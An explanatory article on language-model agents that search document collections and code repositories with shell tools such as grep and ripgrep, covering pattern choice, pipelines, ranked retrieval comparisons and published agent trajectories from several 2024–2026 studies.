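# Language-model agents that search with shell commands such as grep: how they work, how they fail and how to evaluate them

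## What a shell-searching agent does

A shell-searching agent is a language model that searches a folder of files by running command-line programs such as grep and reading their output. The shell is the part of an operating system that accepts typed commands. Coding assistants were the first to work this way, because they have to find the right function in an unfamiliar repository. Researchers have since tried the method on web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and records of past conversations. The usual alternative is a search index, which someone has to build before the first query and which returns a ranked list of documents.

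### The loop

A language model can only read and write text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, to open files. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), a study of search over stored conversations, describes the harness as the layer that assembles the prompt, passes on tool calls, collects their results and controls when the loop ends.

The harness sends the model a text that contains instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's question. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes either another command or a final answer. The full record of reasoning, commands and outputs is called the trajectory.

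The model sees only the file contents that its commands print, and all printed output takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. A careless search can fill much of the window with useless lines, so most harnesses cap the output of a single command. Some also write the results to a file and give the model only the file path, so the model has to open or search that file in a further step. Sen and colleagues call this programmatic delivery, as opposed to the usual inline delivery, where the output goes straight into the context window.

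### One search from question to answer

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes several agent trajectories. One of the shortest comes from SciFact, a test built on 5,183 scientific abstracts, in which the agent receives a claim and has to find the abstracts that support or refute it. The claim here is that radioiodine treatment of non-toxic multinodular goitre (a lumpy enlargement of the thyroid gland) reduces thyroid volume. The agent uses GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and has two tools, a shell and a file reader.

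The agent's first command is `rg -n "radioiodine|radio-iodine|I-131|iodine-131" . | head -n 50`. Ripgrep prints every line in the folder that contains any of four names for the drug, and `head` keeps the first fifty. The results come from several files, including an abstract on the long-term follow-up of patients with non-toxic goitre (9745001.txt), another that estimates radiation doses, and a third on hyperthyroidism, a different condition.

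The model then narrows the search with the pattern `non[- ]toxic multinodular goitre|thyroid volume was reduced|60% reduction`. The last two phrases appear in the abstract, so the model presumably picked them up from the first output, which Li and colleagues print in abridged form. Every line they show from the second output belongs to 9745001.txt, including one with the result that median thyroid volume fell from 73 ml to 29 ml in 24 months.

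At this point the model has its answer, but it runs one more search, which lists the four files that contain "multinodular goitre" or the American spelling "goiter". It opens 9745001.txt, confirms the treatment, the patients and the measured outcome, and names that file as the only relevant one. SciFact's labels also mark it as the only relevant file. However, the model does little to rule out the other three files. It never opens them, and for one of them, 26026009.txt, the published trajectory shows only the file name.

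### The commands

grep reads files line by line and prints the lines that match a pattern. ripgrep, which users type as `rg`, does the same job faster and goes through a folder and all its subfolders without further instruction, although, as Schulz, in *Fast Searching with ripgrep*, points out, it skips some files by default. A handful of commands covers nearly everything in the trajectories that researchers have published:

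- `rg -n "goitre" .` prints every matching line under the current folder, with file name and line number.
- `rg -l "goitre" .` prints only the names of the files that contain a match.
- `rg -i -C 5 "goitre" .` ignores the difference between capitals and small letters, and adds the five lines before and after each match.
- `find . -name "*.txt"` lists files by name and does not look inside them.
- `head -n 50 page.txt` prints the first fifty lines of a file.
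- `sed -n '100,219p' page.txt` prints lines 100 to 219. Many harnesses have a separate reading tool for this, which takes a starting line and a number of lines.

A pattern can be a fixed string or a regular expression. A fixed string matches exactly the characters typed, so `goitre` finds neither "goiter" nor "enlarged thyroid". In a regular expression, a full stop matches any one character, `.*` matches any run of characters, `[- ]` matches a hyphen or a space, and a vertical bar means "or". A backslash before a special character makes it literal. In another of Li and colleagues' trajectories, the question is how many NFL teams St. Louis has had, and the model searches for `St\. Louis Cardinals.*football`. It includes "football" because the city also had a baseball team called the Cardinals. The pattern matches only lines in which "football" comes after the team's name.

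Special characters cause trouble when searching source code, which is full of brackets and full stops. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of `interface{}`, a common expression in Go that a ripgrep user has to write as `interface\{\}`. The `--fixed-strings` option avoids this by treating the whole pattern as literal text.

A vertical bar between two commands, unlike one inside a pattern, joins them into a pipeline, so the output of the left command becomes the input of the right one. `rg "radioiodine" . | rg "goitre"` first finds the lines that mention the drug and then keeps those that also mention the disease. Both words must be on the same line, which is a stricter condition when lines are short. In source code, a line usually holds one statement. In the copy of Wikipedia that Li and colleagues use, each line holds a passage of about a hundred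 words, so the two words only have to occur in the same passage.

The answer is often in a line next to the matching one. The St. Louis search returned a line about two of the teams, the Cardinals and the Rams. The model then printed the neighbouring lines and found a sentence giving the total of four.

grep does not rank its matches by relevance. It prints them as it comes to them, and a line that mentions goitre in passing counts for as much as the line that reports the result of the trial. `head -n 50` therefore keeps the first fifty matches, which need not be the best fifty. All judgement about which match matters falls to the model. Some tools that go by the name of grep do behave differently. The one that Sen and colleagues built for their own harness orders its results by the number of matches, so it is already a step towards a retriever.

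### Ranked retrieval

A retriever takes a query, scores every document in an index against it and returns the k highest-scoring documents, called the top-k list. The common scoring methods are BM25 and embeddings.

BM25 works on shared words. For a query Q and a document D it adds up, over each query word t,

IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L) ]

where f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length and L the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger the fewer documents contain the word, so "radioiodine" weighs far more than "treatment". The constants k₁ and b control how quickly repetition stops adding to the score and how heavily long documents pay for their length. Like grep, BM25 cannot connect "goitre" with "enlarged thyroid". Unlike grep, it does not need every word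 or an exact phrase to be present, and it puts the documents in order.

Embedding retrieval tries to match documents to a query by meaning rather than exact wording. A neural network turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The system computes the document vectors in advance, computes one for the query when it arrives, and returns the documents with the nearest vectors. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the query. However, the results depend on the quality of the embedding model, and someone has to build the index and keep it up to date.

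An agent can also call a retriever as a tool in the same loop, read the list of results and try again with a new query. A retriever's output is much more uniform than a shell's. In the standard set-up of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), each call returns the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of five documents. The agent can change the query but cannot ask for only the lines that contain a certain date.

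### Direct corpus interaction

Li and colleagues call the shell-based method direct corpus interaction (DCI). In their definition, the agent "bypasses any embedding model, vector index, or retrieval API" and works on the raw corpus through a general-purpose command-line interface. It runs `grep` or `ripgrep` to find exact or regular-expression matches, uses `find` and similar tools to navigate folders, and reads parts of files or writes small scripts to inspect the text around a match. The agent gets back what these tools print: matching lines, file paths, counts and details about files.

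The definition specifies how the model accesses the documents and leaves the choice of model and harness open. Li and colleagues tested DCI with two different agents. DCI-Agent-Lite runs GPT-5.4 nano in a minimal harness with a shell and a file reader. DCI-Agent-CC is Claude Code running the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web access switched off. The researchers also ran DCI-Agent-Lite with only grep and a reading tool, and they still count that as DCI.

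They argue that the method helps because a top-k list discards evidence too early. If the decisive document ranks sixth and the list stops at five, later reasoning can't recover it. They add that many steps in a hard search, such as matching an exact name, combining several weak clues or checking the sentence before a match, are awkward to express as a similarity query. They use the term "retrieval interface resolution" for how finely an agent can address the corpus.

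An agent with a retriever can rephrase its query and try again, and an agent with a shell also discards evidence when it adds `head -n 50`, which keeps the first 50 lines without ranking them by relevance. The point about lost evidence is therefore weaker than it sounds. A more solid difference is that the model with a shell writes the cut-off itself and can change it, or replace it with another filter, in its next command. Whether this leads to better answers than an index does has to be tested, and Li and colleagues report large gains in most of their tests. They also accept that indexes remain effective for large collections that do not change. DCI needs no preparation and can handle files that change frequently, but it has to scan the text again for each search.

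### From coding agents to document search

The method comes from software engineering. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, one of the first agents to repair real bugs in large repositories. It already used the loop described above, in which the model writes a thought and a command at each step and the harness returns the result.

The SWE-agent paper argues that a plain shell was not good enough for models of the time. It reports that they wasted turns on long chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, and that grep could return too many irrelevant lines. SWE-agent therefore had its own search commands, `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir`, with a limit of 50 results. A search that exceeded the limit returned only a suggestion to write a more specific query. A file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time.

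With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of bug reports from Python projects. The same model with only a shell solved 11.0%. Most of that gap probably came from something other than search. When Yang and colleagues removed only SWE-agent's special editing command, its score fell to 10.3%. When they removed only the special search commands, which left the model to search with ordinary shell tools, it fell to 15.7%. A third search design, which showed matches one at a time as a text editor does, scored 12.0%. This was worse than having no special search commands, because the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or space in its context window.

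Other coding tools followed. Li and colleagues name the platforms OpenHands and Aider, as well as Agentless, which showed that a simple routine of grepping and reading could perform about as well as full agents. By 2026, shell search was so well established in these products that Li and colleagues could use one of them, Claude Code, to search a collection of web pages.

In late 2026 the main coding agents still ship with tools of this kind. On macOS and Linux, however, Claude Code no longer has separate tools for searching text and file names by default. According to Anthropic, the model instead runs `find` and `grep` in the shell, where these commands start embedded versions of the faster programs bfs and ugrep. On Windows, the file-name tool, Glob, is still included by default. Users can restore the older Grep tool, which runs on ripgrep and by default returns only the names of matching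 files. The move to shell commands complicates comparisons between studies. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, a third of its tool calls went to the separate Grep tool, but on a current Mac the same searches would appear as shell commands.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, includes a standard prompt that tells the model to prefer `rg` for searching text and `rg --files` for finding files by name because they are faster. The guide recommends OpenAI's own shell tool for terminal commands. It says semantic search can also work but takes more tuning and experimentation.

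Other vendors provide separate named tools for searching and reading files. IBM lists `read_file`, `grep`, `glob` (which finds files by name) and `list_files` for its Bob Shell. Snowflake's *CoCo CLI agent tools* lists `read`, `glob`, `grep` and `bash`. Kiro's *Built-in tools*, which covers the command-line agent from Amazon Web Services, lists file reading, glob, grep and shell commands. The names differ slightly, but a model that can write a good grep pattern can use any of these products.

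### BrowseComp-Plus

Much of the evidence on shell search over documents comes from a single benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. It has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents that average about 5,200 words each.

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 that OpenAI researchers wrote to have short answers that are hard to find on the open web but easy to check. In one question, the agent has to name a book published in May of a year between 2013 and 2016. The main character finds a tank of sea creatures and nicknames a boy after an eye colour, the school principal is obsessed with a scoreboard, and the author plays video games in their free time. The answer is *Made You Up*. No single clue identifies the book, and most of the obvious search terms are common words.

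BrowseComp runs on live web search, so two agents tested a month apart may not have the same pages to search. Chen and colleagues made a version in which every agent searches the same documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for pages that support every clue. They dropped questions for which o3 produced no evidence or a page would not download, leaving 1,005. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that justify each clue and checking that the documents together suffice to answer the whole question. Of these questions, 830 passed. In spot checks, the annotators agreed with one another more than 80% of the time on average, which is decent, but some labels may still be wrong.

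To collect distractors, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then gathered up to 100 Google results for each query. The distractors are therefore wrong documents that a reasonable search for part of the question would return. Each question has on average 76 distractors and 6.1 documents with evidence.

Chen and colleagues use "gold" more narrowly than many others do. In their terms, an evidence document supports some clue in the question, and a gold document contains the final answer. Each question has 2.9 gold documents on average. A gold document may not state the answer word for word, so a grep for the answer can miss it. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, the gold document may be a personal page that lists seven papers but never gives the number 7.

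Most of the difficulty is in finding the documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence for each one, but only 14.6% when it had to search for itself with BM25. Using the entire question as a single query also retrieves few of the evidence documents. The top five results contain 1.2% of them with BM25 and 14.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best embedding model they tried.

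The layout of the files also matters for shell search. Li and colleagues stored the collection as text files, in one folder per website, with the page title as the file name. In one trajectory, the question describes a football match through a dozen indirect clues. The model lists the first files in the folder for ESPN's British site. One file name gives the teams, score and date of England's 1–0 win over Belgium in 1990, so the model identifies the match without searching any text.

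BrowseComp-Plus is still in regular use. *CORE* (November 2026) uses all 830 questions with the original documents, as well as newer variants that have the same type of question but collections of six million and 553 million documents.

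## How agents turn a question into a search pattern

Unlike a retriever, which accepts a whole question as its query, grep needs a string that occurs in the text. The model therefore has to decide which words to search for, how literally to match them, which other spellings to allow and which files to search. A poor choice either fills the context window with useless lines or returns nothing.

### Rare words and common words

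A pattern is selective if few documents match it. In the *Made You Up* trajectory that Li and colleagues published, GPT-5.4 nano first searches for "scoreboard", reasoning that the word "might be unique enough". The first matches come from an article on how baseball scoring works. It then tries "principal" and matches text about a botanist whose "principal occupation" was the study of pines. According to *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), such hits force the agent to take unproductive search steps.

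Words that are too common on their own can still work together. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, about the size of BrowseComp-Plus, and one word occurs in 2,000 of them and another in 500. If the words are independent, so that the presence of one tells you nothing about the presence of the other, the expected number of documents with both is

100,000 × (2,000 / 100,000) × (500 / 100,000) = 10.

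An agent can look through ten documents. Adding a third independent word, found in 1,000 documents, would lower the expected number of chance matches to 0.1, so a document that contains all three words is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Words do not occur independently, mainly because documents have topics. If 300 of the 500 documents with "scoreboard" also contain "game", adding "game" to the search leaves 300 documents rather than the 10 expected if the words were independent. Long documents also have more room for every word. If both words occur only in the longer half of the collection, the expected overlap doubles from 10 to 20. Some words appear together less often than chance would predict. Most writers use either "goitre" or "goiter", so a search that requires both excludes nearly every document that contains one of them.

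The best pairs are therefore words that are unrelated outside the document the agent wants. "Scoreboard" and "tank" come from different clues about the book and seldom belong to the same subject. Good pairs are harder to find in BrowseComp-Plus than in ordinary web text. Chen and colleagues collected its distractors by searching for parts of the questions, so words from the same clue will appear together more often than chance predicts.

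Each extra required word also makes the search more likely to miss the right document. If three words each have an independent 80% chance of appearing in that document in the form the model typed, all three appear about 51% of the time.

An agent can count how many lines a pattern matches instead of estimating. In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nine billion parameters to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands. In the prompt, they suggest that the model run `rg -F "pattern" corpus.jsonl | wc -l`, which prints the number of matching lines, and narrow the search if there are too many.

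Common words do less harm when a search tool ranks its results, as BM25 does. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes a keyword search over a physics simulator's manual, in which "conveyor" brings a few commands to the top and "set" has little effect on the ranking.

### Searching for a guessed answer

Sometimes the most selective word to search for is the answer itself. One of Li and colleagues' trajectories starts from the question "what is don quixote's horse's name", which comes from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Claude Code writes that it will look for information about the horse, and its first pattern is `Rocinante`. The question does not contain that name and the model has not yet read anything, so the name must have come from its training.

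The search returns a passage containing "Rocinante (Don Quixote's horse)" and another that also identifies the horse. The model then tries `Don Quixote.*horse`, a pattern that someone who did not know the answer could have written. The published trajectory shows no result for this search. The model concludes that the file is too large for grep to search efficiently, goes back to `Rocinante` and answers. The second pattern would have matched both passages, so the model could have found them without remembering the horse's name, but the search was apparently too slow.

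This is a "guess, then check" query. The model recalls a rare name, then searches the files for a passage that confirms it and that the answer can cite. This is efficient, and it is fine for a user who only wants the right answer. But success with such a query is poor evidence that the agent can find a fact it doesn't already know.

How much a model can answer from memory depends heavily on the questions. Salemi and colleagues also ran their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, without any search. It had an F1 score of 0.27 on Natural Questions and 0.56 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On BrowseComp-Plus it answered only 0.4% of questions correctly. A larger model would presumably remember more, so tests of search need controls for memorized answers.

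An agent may also guess only part of a query. When asked who played the virgin in *Conan the Destroyer*, Claude Code first searches for the film's title and gets a cast list that includes Olivia d'Abo. Its next pattern is `Jehnna\|Olivia d'Abo\|Princess.*Conan`, where `\|` means "or" in this version of grep. The character's name, Jehnna, is not in the output that Li and colleagues print, so the model probably recalled it. A wrong guess would have done little harm, because the other alternatives could still match.

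A wrong guess is more likely to mislead the agent when it is the whole pattern, because it may still return many matches. An agent that searched only for "Bucephalus" to find the name of Don Quixote's horse would get many passages about Alexander the Great. The agent has to check that the matching text states the relation in the question, as "Rocinante (Don Quixote's horse)" does.

Salemi and colleagues excluded such guesses from the example searches they used for training. When the question is which hotel company the Oberoi family is part of, the search may combine "Oberoi family" with "hotel" or "hospitality", but it may not contain the answer, "Oberoi Group". They excluded answers because they expect that an agent in use will not know them, although a strong model evidently does know the name of Don Quixote's horse.

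Embedding retrieval has a similar technique. Methods such as HyDE and Query2doc have a language model write a hypothetical document in response to the query, then use it to improve the search. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) compares such texts with the gold evidence to examine what the model already knew. An embedding search can benefit from a hypothetical document that only resembles the right one, whereas a guess typed into grep has to match the text letter for letter.

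### Names in source code

Source code suits exact search because programmers give classes, functions and variables fixed names, called identifiers, and a program normally has to repeat an identifier exactly wherever it is used. Searching for the name therefore finds both the definition and the places that depend on it, without the need to try synonyms.

*Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in code completion, where a model predicts the next piece of code from what comes before the cursor. In the basic system, Naive GrepRAG, a model reads that code and writes about ten ripgrep commands. The system runs them, ranks the matching snippets by how many words they share with the code before the cursor, and gives the top ten to the model that writes the completion. The model that writes the searches cannot revise them after seeing the results, so the experiment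 tests its choice of patterns rather than a full agent loop.

The researchers classified a random sample of 381 of the 45,615 commands:

| Name in the pattern | Share of commands | What the search is for |
|---|---|---|
| Method (a function that belongs to a class) | 41.47% | Its parameters, and examples of calls to it |
| Class | 35.96% | The methods and attributes it offers |
| Variable | 18.37% | Its type, initial value and other uses |
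| Other strings | 4.20% | Similar pieces of code |

The sample is too small to show that methods outnumber classes. Of the commands, 23.5% contained a wildcard. For example, `class.*ConfigModel` finds `DataConfigModel`, which the model can imitate even if the class it needs does not exist yet.

In one case, a developer is about to call a method of `self.deck` in a poker program. A search for `Deck` finds the class definition in another file, along with code that creates a deck. GraphCoder, another system, which analyses dependencies in the code, ranked the definition ninth and returned only a fragment of it.

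The next table shows the percentage of DeepSeek-V3.2-EXP's completions that are identical to the original code (exact match) on the CrossCodeEval benchmark. Every task in this benchmark requires information from another file.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.57 | 22.49 |
| GraphCoder | 19.44 | 25.20 |
| BM25 | 24.99 | 29.64 |
| RepoFuse (similar code plus import analysis) | 27.50 | 38.62 |
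| RLCoder (a retriever trained for completion) | 36.59 | 39.46 |
| Naive GrepRAG | 38.61 | 41.70 |
| Full GrepRAG | 42.29 | 43.15 |

Naive GrepRAG has a large advantage over BM25, which compares the whole passage before the cursor with each block of code. A class definition may share few words with the code that uses the class. Naive GrepRAG's lead over RLCoder is much less secure, and was less than one point in both languages with a different model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus. On larger Python repositories, in tasks that call the repository's own functions, Naive GrepRAG scored 35.75% and GraphCoder scored 40.60%.

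Wang and colleagues examined 643 CrossCodeEval cases in which Naive GrepRAG failed and at least one rival succeeded. In nearly three quarters of them, the ripgrep commands had found the code that helped the rival. Generic names such as `init`, `config` and `run` were one cause of these failures, because they match all over a repository and push the useful snippet out of the top ten. In the rest, the commands missed that code. Often nothing before the cursor named the class or function that was needed, so there was no identifier to search for.

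Full GrepRAG ranks the snippets with BM25, so generic names count for less, and merges snippets that overlap. Merging helped far more than ranking. In Python, merging alone raised the score from 38.61% to 41.93%, while BM25 ranking alone raised it to 39.12%. Choosing the search words was easy enough for a very small model. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write just the keywords for a fixed command, and the system still scored 40.15% in Python and 42.87% in Java.

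Bug reports are harder to turn into search patterns because the people who write them may not know the relevant identifier. *CodeGrep* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The report mentions `oauth2`, a third-party name, and the coding agent searches for it six times near the start. After 74 actions, the agent still has no solution. When a separate retrieval agent first points it to the file `related.py`, the same agent searches for `OneToOneField` and fixes the bug in 15 actions. This is a single case, but it shows how a rare word can narrow a search to the wrong files.

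An agent that searches for the right identifier may still miss the code it needs. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) finds that grep-based agents sometimes stop at the lines that call a function and never reach the private code that implements the behavior. In its tests, OpenAI's Codex ranked a correct file first in 91.2% of cases but scored 83.6% for finding the right functions within its first ten suggestions.

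### How literally to match

Outside code, the nearest thing to an identifier is a full name or an unusual string. Salemi and colleagues' agent was asked which component of shellite, an explosive, has the formula (ON)CHOH. It searched for that string and found the article on picric acid. The string is the formula for picric acid with its digits missing. The search worked because the digits were missing from the article too, so a search for the correct formula would have found nothing.

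The `-F` (`--fixed-strings`) option was essential here because parentheses in a regular expression only group characters. Without it, the pattern `(ON)CHOH` matches "ONCHOH" rather than "(ON)CHOH". The trained agent uses `-F` in nearly all its searches.

Searching for a full name helps to distinguish people with similar names. The same agent searched for the translator Walter W. Arndt with his middle initial and found that he was born in Istanbul. An agent with an embedding retriever got a zoologist called Walter Arndt as the top result five times in a row and ended without an answer.

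Long phrases are riskier because the whole string has to appear without interruption. One BrowseComp-Plus question describes a footballer whom an opponent "squirted" with a water bottle. Li and colleagues show Claude Code searching for `water bottle squirt` and `water bottle scuffle 2019` and getting "No matches found". These would be reasonable queries for a web search engine, which treats the words separately, but grep looks for them in that order with nothing in between, and few people write such a phrase. The pattern `squirt.*water bottle|water bottle.*squirt` allows either order and any words in the gap.

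By default, grep also matches inside words, so `16` finds "2016" and `run` finds "trunk". The `-w` option limits the search to whole words, but `run` no longer finds "running".

### Different words for the same thing

Vocabulary mismatch occurs when the question and the document express the same thing differently, even if the only difference is an accent. Salemi and colleagues' agent had to find the birthplace of the French politician Édouard Vaillant, but its search for his name together with "born" returned nothing. It later tried "Edouard" without the accent, and the output began with a passage about the author of a book on Vaillant. The agent then answered Paris from memory. The correct answer is Vierzon, which an agent with an embedding retriever found on its first search.

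Salemi and colleagues blame the accent but do not explain exactly how it blocked the match. The passage that the embedding retriever returned prints "Édouard" with its accent, so the search pattern and the passage may store the É differently. Computers can store É as one character or as a plain E followed by a separate accent mark. The two look the same on screen, but ripgrep treats them as different strings, even when it ignores case. Searching for `douard Vaillant` avoids the problem by leaving out the first letter.

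The question comes from PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. PopQA was the only one of eight benchmarks on which the trained agent did significantly worse than the best competing system, with an F1 of 0.486 against 0.510. That system searched with embeddings. When it used BM25 instead, it scored 0.419, below the trained agent. Salemi and colleagues do not say how many of the questions the agent missed involved accents, so the case illustrates a weakness without showing how common it is.

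There are several ways to make a pattern more tolerant:

- **Ignoring case.** `-i` lets "radioiodine" match "Radioiodine" at the start of a title.
- **Alternation.** `goitre|goiter` covers both spellings.
- **Stems.** `goit` covers both as well, and also finds "goitrous". Very short stems match too many unrelated words.
- **Optional characters.** In a regular expression, `.?` stands for any one character or none, so `radio.?iodine` finds the word with a hyphen, with a space or with neither.
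- **Synonyms.** The instructions for writing GrepSeek's training examples suggest replacing "head office" with "headquartered in", "based in" or "located in", and "wife" with "spouse" or "married".

The model has to think of every variant in advance and can easily miss one. The thyroid search from SciFact listed four names for the drug, including "I-131". One of the abstracts it returned has "131-I", which matches none of the four. The search found that abstract only because the next word is "radioiodine", which does match. The list also lacks "radioactive iodine", the phrase in the relevant abstract's stated objective.

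Synonyms for the question's words don't help when the document describes the idea in technical terms. In a biology example from Li and colleagues, the user asks whether insects might be "evolutionarily programmed" to associate light with heat. The relevant documents are about phototaxis (movement towards or away from light) and the difference between proximate and ultimate causes. Claude Code names both subjects in the first turn of the published trajectory and then searches for `phototaxis|light stimulus|positive phototaxis|proximate|ultimate causation`. `positive phototaxis` is redundant because `phototaxis` already matches it, but the other terms connect an everyday question to the language of the field. With grep, that connection depends on what the model knows about the subject.

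### Choosing the files

A model can also narrow a search by limiting which files it covers. In a code repository, `--glob '*.py'` restricts ripgrep to Python files. The *Made You Up* agent adds `--glob='*.txt'` to its searches, which has no effect because every document in that collection is a text file.

File names can be more informative than file types. The same collection has a file called "Made You Up Hardcover May 19, 2015.txt", which gives the book's title and a publication date that fits the question. The agent's first command lists ten file names to see how the collection is organised. Even this can be slow on a very large collection, so *A New Role for Relevance* forbids `ls` and `find` commands that cover the whole corpus.

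Folders helped a great deal in the insect example. The biology collection has 57,359 short documents, but Claude Code searched only a folder called `insects_attracted_to_light`, which contained all five relevant documents. Its name nearly repeats the question. A retriever that indexes only the text of the documents does not have this clue, and few real collections have files sorted by the questions people will ask. The Wikipedia collection has no folders to choose from, because all 21 million passages are in one file.

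Restricting the search is risky when the evidence is spread across several places. In the question about England's match against Belgium, a file name in ESPN's folder identified the match, but the remark about the club Auxerre that answered the question was in the Guardian's folder.

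## How agents filter, chain and keep results

A single pattern often matches hundreds of lines, so agents use one command to filter the output of another. Many questions also need facts from more than one document, so agents use names from one result to write the next search. All the output stays in the model's context window until the harness removes it, which becomes a problem after a few dozen searches.

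### A pipeline, step by step

One question that Salemi and colleagues gave their trained agent asks for the completion year of the tallest self-supporting tower. The agent first runs `rg -F "tallest self-supporting tower" corpus.jsonl | head -n 8` on the Wikipedia file. The results mention two towers, the CN Tower and the Tokyo Skytree, and the model picks the Skytree as the current record holder. It then runs `rg -F "Tokyo Skytree" corpus.jsonl | rg -i -F "completed"`, again with `head` at the end. This pipeline has three stages:

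1. The first `rg` reads all 21 million passages and passes on those that contain "Tokyo Skytree".
2. The second `rg` reads only those passages and keeps the ones that also contain "completed".
3. `head` prints the first few of these and drops the rest.

The first passage in the output gives the completion date, 29 February 2012. The order of the two filters doesn't affect the result, but `head` has to come last. If it came before the second filter, the agent would search only the first few Skytree passages for "completed".

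Putting both filters in one command also saves the model a turn, which usually matters more than the speed of the search. Drenova, in *How We Improved Agentic Search*, timed a coding agent on 60 tasks in one repository and found that running the tools took 0.4% of the total time. The model's work between tool calls took nearly all the rest.

Each line of the Wikipedia file is a complete passage, so the agent gets the surrounding text with the match. In longer files, it has to open the file near the match, using the line number that `-n` prints. In the *Made You Up* trajectory, the agent reads the first 250 lines of an interview with the author and then 120 lines of the book's Amazon page, starting at line 100. Agents also use pipelines to filter a single file. To check a footballer's record, Claude Code prints a long article on FC Barcelona's 2018–19 season, keeps the lines that mention certain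 names, along with three lines of context on each side, and stops after 80 lines.

`head` limits the number of lines, but not their length. The *Made You Up* agent asked for at most fifty lines containing "scoreboard", and the published output still includes a note that 31,242 characters were omitted. Claude Code sometimes uses `head -c 1500`, which keeps the first 1,500 bytes (roughly 1,500 characters). Neither command's output shows how much was dropped, and the best match may be in the missing part. *A New Role for Relevance* therefore searches the most promising files first.

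### Both words on one line

A pipeline such as `rg "A" . | rg "B"` returns only lines that contain both words, so how strict it is depends on how the collection splits its text into lines.

Most articles in the Wikipedia file are split into several passages, each beginning with the article's title. An agent can search for the title together with a detail from anywhere in the article, as in the Skytree search. A search for two details together will not match if they are in different passages.

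For BrowseComp-Plus, Salemi and colleagues cut the documents into 864,837 passages of 700 words, with a new passage starting every 630 words. Two words up to 70 words apart always share at least one passage, and two words 700 or more apart never do. For a distance d in between, if the first word is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the cuts, the chance that they share a passage is

(700 − d) / 630.

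Two clues that are 385 words apart in the same article have a 50% chance of being separated by a cut, so a search for both can fail just because of where the article was cut.

Li and colleagues kept the BrowseComp-Plus documents as ordinary text files, where a line may be a heading, a paragraph or, in some web and PDF exports, a much longer stretch of text. One of their failed trajectories shows the difficulty this can cause. The question asks for a film from the 2000s about a rich person and a poor person, whose director had a dispute with an actor's brother as of November 2023. DCI-Agent-Lite runs `rg -n -i "director" bc_plus_docs | rg -n -i "brother" | head` to find lines containing both words. The first result is from the history page of an association of choirs, which mentions a "Managers and Directors Retreat". It begins with the number 345 because the second `rg` numbers the lines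 it receives, so the first 344 lines with "director" did not contain "brother", and the 345th was unrelated to film.

The model writes that `rg` works line by line, then searches for lines that contain "dispute", either "director" or "actor", and "brother". This time the search returns a long passage about Nigerian graduates and small businesses. An article about the real dispute might name the director in one paragraph and the brother in the next, in which case neither search could find it. The agent eventually answers *The Family Man*, but the correct film is *Dosti: Friends Forever*. Li and colleagues blame patterns that were too broad. The search words were too broad, but requiring them all to appear on the same line may also have been too strict.

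An agent can relax the same-line requirement by printing context lines before the second filter. For example, `rg -C 5 "director" . | rg "brother"` finds "brother" within five lines of "director". ripgrep's multiline option, `-U`, lets a single pattern match across line breaks.

### Testing whole files

To find files that contain both words anywhere, an agent can filter a list of files:

`rg -l "director" . | xargs rg -l "brother"`

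`xargs` passes the file names from the first search to the second, which prints the names of the files that also contain "brother".

Claude Code used this method on the question about the footballer and the water bottle, which gives the number of shots, yellow cards and corners in the match. It listed the files that mention "shots on goal" or "shots on target" and kept those that also mention "corner" or "yellow card". The results included two match reports about Atlanta United, an American club, and an article on Arsenal's statistics for 2024. These are the right kind of document, but none of them covers an English match from 2019. A 5,000-word document can contain both search terms in unrelated passages, so the agent still has to check how they are connected.

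File names with spaces also cause a problem, because `xargs` normally treats a space as the end of a name. It would split `Made You Up Hardcover May 19, 2015.txt` into `Made`, `You`, `Up` and so on. The collection that DCI-Agent-Lite searched has many names like this, but Claude Code's copy had underscores instead of spaces. The command `rg -0 -l "director" . | xargs -0 rg -l "brother"` avoids the problem by separating the names with a null character.

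The agent that Salemi and colleagues trained searches a collection stored in a single file, so file lists don't help it. It may use fourteen commands, which do not include `xargs`.

### From one fact to the next search

In a multi-step, or multi-hop, question, the agent needs the answer to one part before it can search for the next. The football question whose answer is Auxerre contains no names. Claude Code finds the file on England's match against Belgium and learns that David Platt scored. It then opens a *Guardian* article in which Platt says the goal was "all technique", as the question requires. In the same article, one teammate praises the Belgian player Enzo Scifo and another remembers him at Auxerre.

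The question is about the older of two players on the losing team who were born less than a month apart. The agent opens the Wikipedia pages for Scifo and Stéphane Demol, which give their birth dates as 19 February and 11 March 1966. Scifo is older, so the answer is Auxerre. The run took 80 turns, and Li and colleagues print six of them.

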